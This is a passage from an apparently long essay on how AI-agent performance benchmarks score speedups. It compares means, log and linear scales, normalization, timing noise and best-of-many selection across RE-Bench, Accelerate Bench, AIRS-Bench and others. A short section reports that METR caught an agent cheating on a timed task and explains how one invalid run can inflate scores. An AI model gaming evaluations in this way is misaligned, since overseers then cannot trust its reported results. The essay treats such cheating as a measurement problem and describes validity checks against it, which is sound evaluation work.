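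Nematallah replies to Eeckhout that the harmonic mean is appropriate only when absolute reductions in runtime matter, which implicitly assumes that someone runs the programs back to back. Equal-time weighting partly resolves this objection, since it stops a program from counting more just because it is long. But the harmonic and geometric means still treat repeated gains differently. With two programs, doubling the speed of one twice gives speedups of 4 and 1, while doubling the speed of each once gives 2 and 2. The geometric mean is 2 either way, but the harmonic mean is 1.6 in the first case and 2 in the second, because doubling the same program's speed again saves less time. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user has a fixed amount of work to do.

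### What benchmarks for AI agents use

Many benchmarks of agents that write faster code use the geometric mean. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) have agents write 210 low-level programs for AI chips. They take the geometric mean of the speedups over each program's test cases and then over programs, so a program with more test cases doesn't count for more. They use the geometric mean because, if one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the changes should cancel. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which, they say, wrongly suggests a net improvement.

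A doubling and a halving of speed don't cancel for every user. If both programs originally took 100 seconds, they now take 50 and 200, so running each once takes 250 seconds instead of 200, and someone with a fixed workload loses time. But someone who runs each program repeatedly for an hour now completes 90 runs instead of 72, a gain of 25%, so the arithmetic mean is correct for that user. "No change" is the right answer only if a doubling and a halving matter equally wherever they happen, so the argument assumes what it was meant to support.

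In *FORMULACODE*, Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) test agents on real performance problems from scientific Python libraries. Each problem has an average of 265 workloads that exercise different parts of the code, and the overall speedup is the geometric mean across workloads. The researchers justify using ratios because they have no units, which allows comparisons between very different workloads. That is a good reason to use speedups instead of seconds, but it applies equally to all three means.

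The geometric mean also didn't stop large gains on easy tasks from swaying Sehgal and colleagues' results. Claude 4.0 Sonnet had the highest overall speedup, 1.099, in the agent framework Terminus 2, but reached only 1.054 in another framework, OpenHands. OpenHands came first when they instead subtracted the human expert's speedup from the agent's on each workload. They explain that easier tasks usually allow the expert a large speedup too, so the subtraction removes much of the advantage. (They call the summary of these differences a geometric mean, but it can't literally be one, because many of the differences are negative.) The subtraction combines a measure of proportional gain with a measure of difficulty.

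*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) also takes geometric means, first over inputs and then over the tasks an agent solves, with no upper limit on the score. Its repeated runs show why the choice of mean matters even for a single agent. On one task, attempts by the same model ranged from about half to 100 times the original speed. If an agent with 40 tasks had one such lucky 100× run and left the other 39 programs unchanged, its arithmetic mean speedup would be 3.5, its geometric mean 1.12 and its harmonic mean 1.03.

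How a benchmark treats failures can matter as much. Sehgal and colleagues count a broken program as a speedup of 1, as if its user had gone back to the original version. Zang and colleagues leave failures out of the average, so an agent that succeeds only where good speedups are available can outscore one that also handles harder cases. In *KernelGenBench*, the agent with the highest speedup (1.02) solved 47% of the tasks, while the agent that solved the most (87%) had a speedup of 0.78. Zang and colleagues therefore warn against ranking agents by speedup alone.

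Harmonic means are less common. According to Liu and colleagues, SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of optimizing whole code repositories, takes the harmonic mean of the agent's speedup relative to the expert's. This relative speedup is the expert's runtime divided by the agent's, so the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the agent's average runtime, measured on each task in units of the expert's runtime. It weights the tasks as if the expert's programs all took the same time, whereas the mean saving weights them as if the starting programs did. GSO, a similar benchmark, reports whether an agent reaches a speed target based on the expert's solution.

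### The weights hidden in a normalized log score

RE-Bench's log score for runtime looks like another way to compute a geometric mean, but it isn't one. Let s be the starting runtime, r the reference runtime and x the agent's runtime. The agent's speedup is S = s/x and the reference's is R = s/r. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio,

log score = (ln s − ln x) / (ln s − ln r) = ln S / ln R

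Averaging ln S over tasks would give the logarithm of the geometric mean of S. RE-Bench divides each ln S by ln R before averaging, so each task has a weight of 1/ln R. If every task has the same R, this average ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean. Otherwise, the same proportional gain counts for more on some tasks than on others.

A further 10% speedup always adds ln 1.1 / ln R to a task's score, where R is the reference's speedup over the starting program. This is 0.52 points when R is 1.2 and 0.04 points, less than a tenth as much, when R is 10.

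In RE-Bench, a 10% speedup is worth nearly the same in the two runtime environments, 0.087 in the kernel environment and 0.090 in the finetuning one, because their references are 2.98 and 2.89 times faster. The gap is wider in the two loss environments, where the references cut the excess loss by very different factors. Dividing the excess loss by 1.1 adds 0.05 in Fix Embedding and 0.14 in the restricted-architecture environment. In AutoLab, the value of a speedup also varies between runtime tasks. If the reference scores 1, a 10% speedup is worth 0.037 on the sorting task and 0.010 on the task whose reference is 10,000 times faster.

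Linear scores have hidden weights too. A linear score is (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/R), the agent's runtime savings as a share of the reference's. A first 10% speedup scores 0.55 if R is 1.2 and 0.10 if R is 10, so the weights differ 5-fold, compared with 13-fold for log scores. The difference is smaller because savings can't exceed 100%, while the logarithm of the reference's speedup has no upper limit.

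In this example, one task has a 1.2× reference and another has a 10× reference. One agent matches the 1.2× reference and leaves the second program unchanged. The other agent makes the second program three times faster and leaves the first unchanged.

| Rule | 1.2× and 1× | 1× and 3× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean runtime savings | 8% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of speedups | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Harmonic mean of speedups relative to the expert's | 0.18 | 0.44 |
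| Mean linear score | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Mean log score | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The agent that tripled a program's speed is ahead under the first three rules and behind on both normalized scores. Dividing by the reference's gain reverses the order, and the logarithm only widens the margin. SWE-fficiency's rule also uses the expert's result, but it gives more weight to tasks where the expert's gain was large. An untouched program counts as 10 units of runtime if the expert made it ten times faster and as only 1.2 units if the expert gained 20%, so neglecting the task with the large gain greatly lowers the score.

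One can defend the weights in a normalized score as a correction for difficulty. If an expert could make a program only 20% faster, the program was probably already well written, and matching the expert may be as impressive as making a carelessly written one ten times faster. But then the score measures proportional gain within a task and something closer to difficulty across tasks, and its average has no simple meaning in time or money.

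The gap also depends on how slow the designer made the starting program, which has nothing to do with the agent's skill. Suppose the reference program takes 25 seconds on each of two tasks. Agent A's programs take 50 seconds on both, while agent B's take 25 seconds on the first and 70 on the second. The table compares the agents when both starting programs take 100 seconds, and again when the first starting program takes 1,000 seconds but the agents produce the same programs.

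| | A, start at 100 s | B, start at 100 s | A, start at 1,000 s | B, start at 1,000 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of speedups | 2.00 | 2.39 | 6.32 | 7.56 |
| Mean runtime savings | 50% | 53% | 73% | 64% |
| Mean log score | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

B's geometric mean is 20% higher than A's in both cases, because the starting runtimes cancel when one agent's mean is divided by the other's. On mean savings and on the mean log score, A overtakes B only because the first starting program became slower. Fleming and Wallace made the same argument about reference machines, and it matters for benchmarks whose designers write slow programs on purpose. Taking the logarithm of runtime would by itself keep an arbitrary baseline from affecting the comparison, as the geometric mean does, but normalizing each task by its reference removes that protection.

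## What happened when the same agents were scored both ways

For a few benchmarks, researchers have published scores for the same runs with and without a logarithm. The most detailed comparison is in *Accelerate Bench*, where Liu and colleagues give each agent eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs.

### Savings against log speedup in Accelerate Bench

Version 1.1 of the benchmark (November 2026) compares 16 agents. The main score is mean runtime savings, where an incorrect or slower program counts as 0. This score is linear, and its reference solution takes zero time.

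Liu and colleagues also report each agent's geometric mean speedup, counting incorrect and slower programs as 1×. This gives the same ranking as average log speedup. Both reported summaries use the same 512 runs, so any difference in ranking comes from the transform alone.

| Agent | Mean savings (place) | Geometric mean (place) | Tasks at 1.25× or more | 2× or more | 5× or more | 10× or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
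| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% (1) | 3.83× (2) | 32 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% (2) | 3.94× (1) | 27 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% (3) | 2.42× (4) | 25 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% (4) | 2.40× (6) | 24 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% (7) | 2.47× (3) | 22 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% (tied 11) | 1.92× (tied 14) | 24 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% (15) | 2.13× (12) | 16 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

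Kimi K3 ranks seventh on savings and third on the geometric mean. It sped up 13 programs by at least 2× and seven by at least 5×, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 17 and four. A 5× speedup scores 1.6 times as much as a 2× speedup under savings (0.8 against 0.5) and 2.3 times as much on the log scale that the geometric mean uses. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks and reached 1.25× on 24 of them, but it drops on the geometric mean because only one of its speedups was 10× or more. Grok 4.6 rises three places even though it left half the programs below 1.25×.

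The two Claude agents swap first place, but the table counts three of Opus 5.5's runs as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them after flagging their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. On its other 29 tasks, Opus averages 65.6% savings. Sonnet's average on the same 29 works out to about 68%, so the stopped runs explain most of the gap in savings, but Opus still trails without them.

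On the log measure, leaving out the three tasks would widen Opus's lead. Opus's geometric mean over the remaining 29 tasks would be about 4.5×, and Sonnet's could be at most about 4.0×, given how much Sonnet saved on the three. The stopped runs therefore did not cause the disagreement between the two scales over these agents.

In the published table, however, Opus's lead on the geometric mean is much easier to overturn than Sonnet's lead on savings. If Opus had been 2.5 times slower on one of its successful tasks, the two agents would have tied on that measure. Sonnet's lead on savings equals about two and a half whole tasks, so no change to a single run could erase it.

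Across all 16 agents, 12 of the 120 possible pairs change order between the two measures. Of these 12 pairs, Sonnet and Opus have the largest gap, at 8.0 points of savings, and in nine pairs the two agents are within about 4 points of each other. Each agent ran only once per task. When Liu and colleagues ran Tencent's Hy4-Preview three times, its savings score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so most of the reversed pairs were too close to order reliably.

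Changing the starting programs had a smaller effect than changing the transform. Liu and colleagues recomputed savings relative to versions of the programs whose standard compiler and runtime settings were already tuned. Every agent's score fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but only two pairs of agents changed order.

### Seven scoring rules on one set of results

Liu and colleagues ran a fuller sensitivity study on version 1.0, which had 12 agents. Version 1.0 scores aren't comparable with those of version 1.1 because the tests, task instructions and machines changed in between. The team scored the same 384 runs under seven rules: runtime savings, the plain logarithm of the speedup, and five logarithms with a cap K, beyond which further speedup adds nothing to the score.

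| Scoring rule | Credit for 2× | 4× | 8× | Share of all credit from two tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime savings | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 22.1% |
| Log speedup, no cap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 38.4% |
| Log, capped at 2× | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.7% |
| Log, capped at 4× | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 22.7% |
| Log, capped at 8× | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 29.4% |
| Log, capped at 16× | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Log, capped at 32× | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 36.9% |

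The last column shows the share of all agents' total credit that comes from two of the 32 tasks. One, adapted from the supercomputing benchmark HPCG, solves a large system of linear equations. The equations have a regular structure that allows a much more direct solution, and the best agent made the program 89 times faster. The other generates text with a small language model, and every agent at least doubled its speed.

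If every task earned equal credit, these two would account for 6% of the total. They account for 22% under savings because agents achieved little on many of the other tasks. The logarithm raises their share to 38% because it gives the largest gains more credit relative to smaller ones. An 89× speedup scores about twice as much as a 2× speedup under savings, but 6.5 times as much under the uncapped logarithm.

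The cap affects task weights about as much as the logarithm does. A log score capped at 4× gives the two tasks almost the same share as runtime savings does, and raising the cap from 2× to 32× more than doubles that share. A description such as "log-scaled speedup" is therefore incomplete without the cap.

The effect on the ranking is much smaller. GPT-6 Astra ranks first under six of the seven rules. Hy4-Preview ranks first under the uncapped logarithm, with a geometric mean of 2.13× against Astra's 2.11×, even though Astra leads on savings by 40.3% to 36.5%. All other rank changes involve agents within 2 points of each other on savings.

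The HPCG task more than accounts for Hy4-Preview's lead on the log scale. Hy4-Preview removed 99% of the runtime on that task and Astra removed 97%, a difference that changes the savings average by only 0.06 points. But Astra's speedup was roughly 33×, while Hy4-Preview's, allowing for rounding, was between 67× and 89×. Capping speedups at 32× removes nearly all of the difference on the task and puts Astra back in first place.

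Whether Hy4-Preview should win depends on the workload. Those last two percentage points hardly matter to someone who solves the equations once, but they let someone who does so all day solve at least 1.7 times as many.

### Scores normalized to the best program

Two further scores in the same study are the closest to RE-Bench's method. *Accelerate Bench* has no expert solution for each task, so Liu and colleagues used the fastest correct program from any of the 12 agents as the reference solution and computed both a linear and a log score.

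| Agent | Mean savings | Normalized, linear | Normalized, log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.3% | 71.3% | 67.3% |
| Hy4-Preview | 36.5% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.9% | 50.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 29.9% | 53.5% | 47.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1% | 48.0% | 44.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.3% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 44.9% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.6% | 32.0% | 26.2% |
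| GLM-5.2 | 19.9% | 31.2% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.1% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| Hy3 | 9.8% | 15.5% | 12.3% |

Every agent's log score is 2.5 to 6.2 points lower than its linear score. The log score must be lower when no result beats the reference. Only one of the 66 pairs of agents changes order. GLM-5.2 is ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.1 points on the linear scale and behind it by 0.2 on the log scale.

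Normalizing changes the ranking more than taking the logarithm does. Switching from plain savings to the normalized linear score moves GLM-5.3-Flash from sixth to fourth and Kimi K3 from eleventh to eighth. The ranks shift because normalization gives the best speedup on each program a full point, and those speedups range from 1.002× on Fluidity, a fluid-dynamics program, to 89× on HPCG.

This also explains why Hy4-Preview loses the lead it had under the uncapped logarithm. When scores are normalized by the best speedup, its faster HPCG program gains at most about a quarter of one task's full score over Astra's, or 0.8 points in the average. Astra's better results on tasks with small possible gains outweigh that.

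Changing the reference can have an even larger effect, without any logarithm. Liu and colleagues also took the harmonic mean of each agent's speed relative to the best program. Hy4-Preview ranks first on this measure, and Kimi K3 ranks last because its HPCG run failed. An unimproved HPCG program takes 89 times as long as the best one, and this run accounts for about 59% of Kimi K3's total relative runtime.

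For HPCG, they also wrote their own fast solver to see how an expert reference might compare. It ran 21 to 22 times faster than the original, and a program from DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran about 26 times faster. With the human-written solver as the reference, the agent's program would score about 1.01 on the linear scale and between 1.05 and 1.07 on the log scale. The agent's program was 19% to 25% faster than the reference, but the linear score barely reflects this.

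### AIRS-Bench with and without the march of nines

In *AIRS-Bench* (February 2026), Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents on 20 machine-learning tasks, with at least ten runs per task. The metrics are mostly accuracies and prediction errors. The main score uses the march-of-nines transform, and an appendix repeats the analysis with the raw metric. Both scales run from the worst valid result to the best published one, and a failed run counts as 0.

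Averaged over all tasks and agents, the score is 0.33 on the linear scale and 0.21 on the log scale. A reader could therefore conclude from the same runs that these agents get either a third or only a fifth of the way to the published results.

The drop varies widely across tasks, as the selection below shows. A task ranked first has the highest average score over all agents, so Lupidi and colleagues treat it as the easiest.

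| Task | Log score (place) | Linear score (place) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.48 (1) | 0.52 (6) |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.48 (2) | 0.52 (7) |
| Spatial extent of a molecule's electrons | 0.32 (5) | 0.68 (1) |
| Free energy of a molecule | 0.28 (9) | 0.60 (3) |
| Long answers to questions | 0.10 (15) | 0.10 (16) |
| Web-traffic forecasting | 0.07 (16) | 0.37 (9) |

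Web-traffic forecasting looks moderately difficult on the linear scale but is one of the hardest tasks on the log scale. The tasks whose scores drop most from the linear to the log scale all measure prediction error, where one very bad run can greatly stretch the scale.

Suppose the worst run on a task has an error 1,000 times the published one, and a typical valid run has an error 30 times the published one. The typical run scores 0.97 on the linear scale and 0.51 on the log scale. If 60% of runs are valid, the averages are 0.58 and 0.30, which are close to the real figures for the free-energy task. Here, the linear average mostly measures how often agents submitted a valid solution. The log average still distinguishes good valid solutions from bad ones, though it also depends on how bad the worst run was.

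On the sentence task, by contrast, the range is much narrower and some runs beat the published result. Those runs score higher on the log scale than on the linear scale. One agent reached an accuracy of 93.1%, against the published 90.5%. If the worst run had an accuracy of 50%, for example, that result would score 1.06 on the linear scale and 1.19 on the log scale. These higher scores partly offset the lower scores that weaker runs get on the log scale.

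Lupidi and colleagues also sort the tasks by average score into four groups of five, from "easy" to "expert". The easy group averages 0.39 on the log scale and 0.60 on the linear scale, but only two tasks are in that group on both scales. Nine of the 20 tasks change groups. The five tasks that are easiest on the log scale average 0.54 on the linear scale, so about a quarter of the apparent rise from 0.39 to 0.60 comes from the change in which tasks are in the easy group.

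The four groups together contain all 20 tasks in either version, so averaging over the groups gives a fair comparison of the agents' scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that organizes the model's work. A greedy scaffold develops several solutions and keeps improving the best one, a ReAct scaffold works through one sequence of steps, and a one-shot scaffold makes a single attempt.

| Scaffold | Log score | Linear score |
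| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy (6 agents) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| ReAct (2 agents) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| One-shot (6 agents) | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The order is the same on both scales, but the distances are not. The ReAct agents reach 92% of the greedy agents' average on the linear scale and 74% on the log scale. Someone deciding whether the extra complexity of a greedy search was worthwhile could come to different conclusions from the two columns. (ReAct ran with only two of the six models, so neither column isolates the effect of the scaffold.)

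The paper lists individual agents' overall averages only on the log scale. The best three, all greedy, score 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391. With gaps this small, a different transform could easily change which agent comes first, but the order means little on either scale.

### Similar comparisons elsewhere

Taking logarithms can also spread credit more evenly across tasks. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the energy that language models use on seven tests. Adding up the raw energies lets long tests dominate. One coding test accounts for 27% to 36% of the variation between models, while a test of following instructions accounts for 3% to 7%. Under the geometric mean, which averages logarithms, each test accounts for 9% to 20%, much closer to an equal share of 14%.

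The effect is the opposite of that in *Accelerate Bench* because the logarithm replaces a different kind of measure. Raw energies can be arbitrarily large, so taking logarithms limits the influence of the biggest test. Runtime savings already lie between 0 and 1, and replacing them with log speedups removes that limit.

The ranking of models barely changes in the energy study either. The rank correlation between the two methods is 0.985 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical order.

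Other scoring decisions can matter more than the logarithm. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-scored eight agents' published results on the 498 tasks of SWE-fficiency in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* The benchmark divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios. A task at this minimum weighs as much in the mean as 1,000 tasks on which the agent matches the expert.

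As a result, the ten worst tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of an agent's total weight. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, six of the eight agents changed rank and eight of the 28 pairs changed order. GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. They don't recommend 0.5, but the result shows how much the ranking depended on the penalty for one very bad task.

Chen and colleagues didn't test a logarithm, but one of their examples shows what it would do. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at 0.00134 of the expert's speed on one task. That task supplies a third of the total weight in its score, and leaving it out would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34. In a geometric mean over the same 498 tasks, that result would lower the average by only 1.3%.

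### How much the rankings moved

The table counts the pairs of agents whose order changes when only the scoring rule changes. It leaves out pairs that tie, to the published precision, under either rule.

| Change of rule | Agents | Pairs that change order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings to geometric mean, Accelerate Bench 1.1 | 16 | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Savings to geometric mean, Accelerate Bench 1.0 | 12 | 3 of 66 (5%) |
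| Normalized linear to normalized log, Accelerate Bench 1.0 | 12 | 1 of 66 (2%) |
| Savings to normalized linear, Accelerate Bench 1.0 | 12 | 5 of 66 (8%) |
| Minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, SWE-fficiency | 8 | 8 of 28 (29%) |

These percentages also depend on how similar the agents are, since closely matched agents change places more easily. In *Accelerate Bench*, the logarithm mostly reordered agents that were already close together. It changed the scores and the weight of individual tasks more than it changed the rankings. The effect on scores was especially large in AIRS-Bench, where the logarithm lowered the average score by more than a third.

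The single reversal between the two normalized scores is the most relevant result for RE-Bench, because METR also divides each gain by a reference solution's gain. But in that comparison the best agent's program was the reference, so no agent could score above 1, whereas RE-Bench has no such limit. The choice of scale would probably have little effect on the order of agents that mostly fall short of the reference solutions. Among agents that often beat them, one very fast kernel could decide first place, as the HPCG program did for Hy4-Preview.

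## How each scale can misstate progress

### Large gains that a linear score hides

On a linear scale, a task can look finished while agents are still making it much faster. In Liu and colleagues' version 1.0 results for *Accelerate Bench*, the twelve agents cut the runtime of the text-generation task by 85% to 94%. Their scores are within nine points of each other and close to the maximum, but the fastest program is roughly 2.5 times as fast as the slowest. On the HPCG task, the eleven correct programs cut runtime by 92% to 99%, which corresponds to speedups of about 12× to 89×.

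Linear scaling compresses gains more as agents improve. An agent with a 10× speedup on every task would average 90%. Halving every runtime would then raise its average to 95%, and halving them again would add only 2.5 points. Progress would seem to be slowing even though both rounds cut runtime by the same proportion. That impression is fair for a fixed workload but misleading if people would run a faster program more often.

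Liu and colleagues deal with this by also reporting the share of tasks on which each agent reaches 5× and 10× speedups. A designer could instead choose new fixed points. If RE-Bench's reference kernel became the starting solution and a 0.8-millisecond kernel became the reference, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.4 milliseconds would add 0.5 to the linear score, compared with 0.13 now. However, old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Giving the program a bigger input wouldn't help if it lengthened every runtime by the same factor, because that factor cancels.

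### Savings too small to matter

A log score gives the same credit for every halving of runtime, whether it saves hours or microseconds. In the AutoLab task whose reference solution cuts the runtime from 10 seconds to 1 millisecond, going from 10 seconds to 5 adds 0.075 to the score, and so does going from 1 millisecond to half a millisecond. The latter saves about eight minutes a day if the program runs a million times a day, but only half a second at a thousand runs a day, which is unlikely to justify the effort.

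One correction is to add a fixed allowance to every runtime before taking the logarithm. With an allowance of 10 milliseconds, the first halving in that task raises the score by 0.10 and the late one raises it by 0.007. Further savings stop counting once the runtime falls below roughly the allowance, so the designer has to know something about how people use the program to choose it.

Normalization can also make a negligible percentage saving look large, and taking the logarithm makes almost no difference. When Liu and colleagues used the fastest program from any agent as the reference, the best result on ICON, an atmosphere model, saved only about 2.1% of the runtime. An agent that saved 1% would therefore have scored almost half a point on either scale.

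Without normalization, such results hardly matter. Of the 384 runs in the same data, 24 saved less than 1% of the runtime, and setting them to zero changed no agent's average savings by more than 0.09 points. A benchmark that normalizes should leave out tasks where the reference barely improves on the starting solution, or find a better reference for them.

### Slowness built into the starting solution

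A program can be slow because the problem is hard or because someone set the program up badly. Neither a log nor a linear scale distinguishes between these causes, so an agent gets the same credit for a given speedup whether it comes from a clever new algorithm or from switching on a compiler option that should have been on from the start.

Liu and colleagues built a configuration-only baseline for version 1.1 to find out how much of this slack their tasks contained. They used a predetermined recipe that changed build and runtime settings but no source code. They tried the compiler's highest optimization level, then each application's own option for vector instructions (which process several numbers at once), then a thread count that matched the available processor cores. For each task, they kept the fastest version that passed the public tests.

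The recipe made little difference on most tasks, and on 23 of the 32 the baseline was the original program. The exception was GROMACS, a molecular-dynamics program that came with vector instructions turned off. Turning them on made it 2.23 times faster. The next largest speedups were 1.25 and 1.16 times.

GPT-6 Astra sped up GROMACS by 2.18× to 2.21× in three runs, slightly less than the settings alone did. Over three runs of the whole benchmark, its average savings were 50.6% relative to the original programs and 48.5% relative to the tuned ones. GROMACS accounted for 1.7 points of that 2.1-point difference.

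The two scales handle this slack differently once an agent goes beyond it. Suppose an agent made GROMACS ten times faster than the original, which is 4.5 times faster than the tuned version:

| | Measured from the original | Measured from the tuned version | Credit due to the settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime savings, 2.23× program | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Runtime savings, 10× program | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
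| Log speedup, 2.23× program | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Log speedup, 10× program | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

On the linear scale, the slack matters a lot for an agent that stops at the settings and much less for one that continues. On the log scale, both agents keep the full 0.80.

Across the whole benchmark, the recorded configuration gains imply that switching to the tuned baselines would lower an agent's geometric mean speedup by at most about 4%. The leading agents' means are close to 4×, so poor baseline settings explain very little of their speedup.

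However, the recipe can't detect a slow algorithm. It gave no speedup on HPCG, where GPT-6 Astra reached 29× to 37× and a human-written direct solver reached more than 20×. Whether that speedup counts as slack depends on whether a competent engineer would have used a direct solver from the start. The same question arises for the simple optimizations that METR left available in RE-Bench's starting solutions. Scoring a quickly tuned version of each starting solution would show how much of the reference's gain comes from these optimizations.

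On eight tasks, the highest optimization level changed the numerical output enough to fail the correctness check, so a designer tuning the starting programs can't use that level for every task.

### Timing noise

No two timings of a program are exactly alike. If a measured runtime is too long by a small fraction ε, the scores change by approximately

log score: −ε / ln(s/r)

linear score: −ε · x / (s − r)

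where s is the starting runtime, r the reference runtime and x the agent's true runtime. The spread of the log score is therefore roughly the relative timing error divided by the logarithm of the reference's speedup, whatever the agent's own runtime.

Liu and colleagues measured this error for one optimized HPCG program and found that its total runtime varied by 14.5% between rounds (the standard deviation divided by the mean). That is unusually high. For submissions from two agents that they timed repeatedly, the typical variation in speedup was about 3%. Applied to RE-Bench's kernel environment, the two figures give these spreads:

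| Kernel runtime | Log, 14.5% error | Linear, 14.5% error | Log, 3% error | Linear, 3% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.76 ms (starting solution) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 ms (reference solution) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 ms | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The table uses the same relative error at every speed, but relative error is often larger for short programs. A stray delay of 0.05 milliseconds adds 1% to the starting kernel's runtime and 6% to that of a 0.8-millisecond kernel. It lowers both scores by 0.016 on the linear scale, but on the log scale it lowers the starting kernel's score by 0.01 and the faster kernel's by 0.06.

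The HPCG timings were also noisier after optimization. Within a single input size, they typically varied by 3.5% for the original program and 34% for the optimized one. A designer who estimates noise by timing the starting solution will therefore underestimate it for the fastest submissions, where a log scale is most sensitive.

Timing noise affects the score more when the reference is weak. The best program for Fluidity was only 1.002 times faster than the original, and ln 1.002 is about 0.002. With that program as the reference, a 2% timing error would move the log score by ten points and the linear score by nearly as much.

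#### The best of many runs

Averaging several timings reduces noise, but taking the best of several raises the score on average, because the winner is selected partly for a lucky timing. Suppose an agent submits 16 kernels that all truly take 0.8 milliseconds, and timing errors follow a bell curve. The best of the 16 timings is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. With the 14.5% error, the winning kernel would look 0.24 points better than it is on the log scale and 0.07 points better on the linear scale. Averaging over many tasks wouldn't remove this bias, because it goes in the same direction on every task.

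A log scale also gives more weight to timing errors that make a kernel look faster than to equal errors that make it look slower. Measuring a kernel's runtime as 30% too short adds 0.33 to its log score, while measuring it as 30% too long subtracts 0.24. Choosing the best run favors the errors that raise the score, which are the ones the log scale enlarges.

RE-Bench results often use the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a simulated budget of 32 hours per task, split into 16 attempts of two hours each. The evaluators ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs, and took the highest score in each sample. For the scaling-law experiment, they averaged the runs instead, because the agent can't see its scores and so can't choose its best attempt.

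Most of the benefit from repeated attempts is real, because some attempts produce better programs and the agent can keep the best one. If the 16 kernels' true log scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner would look 0.58 better than the average kernel, and about 0.10 of that would be timing luck. Timing the winning program again and reporting only the new result, much as METR did in the NanoGPT speedrun, removes the part due to luck.

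#### Noise around zero and around the pass mark

Many benchmarks give slower programs a score of 0, so timing noise can raise the average score even when it is symmetric. When Liu and colleagues scored all 32 unmodified programs against themselves, the average was 0.40% instead of 0, because programs that happened to run faster gained points while slower ones lost none. The unmodified version of VPIC, a plasma simulation, came out at 1.014× in one measurement and 1.070× in another.

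Noise can also affect whether a program is judged correct. When Liu and colleagues judged 173 finished submissions twice, ten passed once and failed once. Seven of these had a numerical error close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run in one of the two evaluations. If a program with an 89× speedup failed this way on a benchmark with 32 tasks, the agent would lose 3 points of average savings but 13% of its geometric mean speedup. Judging each final program several times would catch such cases.

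### Runtimes that are too good to be true

Log scores for runtime have no upper limit, so a single false result can dominate an average. If a faulty timer recorded one microsecond for a RE-Bench kernel, the log score would be 7.8 and the linear score 1.51.

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on each of the other six environments. With a correct score of 0 for the invalid kernel, the agent's average would be 0.43. The false result would raise it to 1.54 on the log scale, well above the reference solutions, and to 0.64 on the linear scale. Both averages are too high, but only the log average would make an ordinary agent look superhuman.

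Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the case of cheating METR found on a timed task was completely unexpected, since his team wasn't testing for deception. Cheating is a bigger problem for best-of-many scoring than for averages over runs, because a single invalid run that nobody notices replaces all the valid ones in the score.

The remedy is to check validity before computing any score. Liu and colleagues rebuild each submitted program, run it on private inputs and compare the full output. In tests on 14 versions of two tasks, these checks accepted all six valid versions and rejected all eight invalid ones. Four of the invalid versions had passed older tests that examined only one component of the program.

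When a check fails, the result should count as 0 and stay in the average. If the evaluators dropped it, the agent in the example would average 0.50 over the remaining six environments, so it would gain from cheating on a task it couldn't do.

Counting successes also limits how much an invalid result can distort the score if the checks miss it. *NatureBench* (2026) tests agents on 90 scientific tasks, and a validity judge looks for shortcuts after each run. Its main score is the share of tasks on which an agent beats the published result by more than a set margin. An undetected invalid result can therefore add at most 1.1 percentage points, however extreme it is. But a huge valid improvement also counts no more than a modest one.

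### Straight lines and forecasts

Plotting scores against time adds another way to go wrong, because a straight line means something different on each scale. A constant yearly rise in a log score means that runtime falls by a constant factor each year. If agents' kernels gained 0.5 points a year on RE-Bench's log scale, they would become 1.72 times faster every year:

| Year | Runtime | Log score | Linear score |
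| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.76 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.76 ms | 0.5 | 0.63 |
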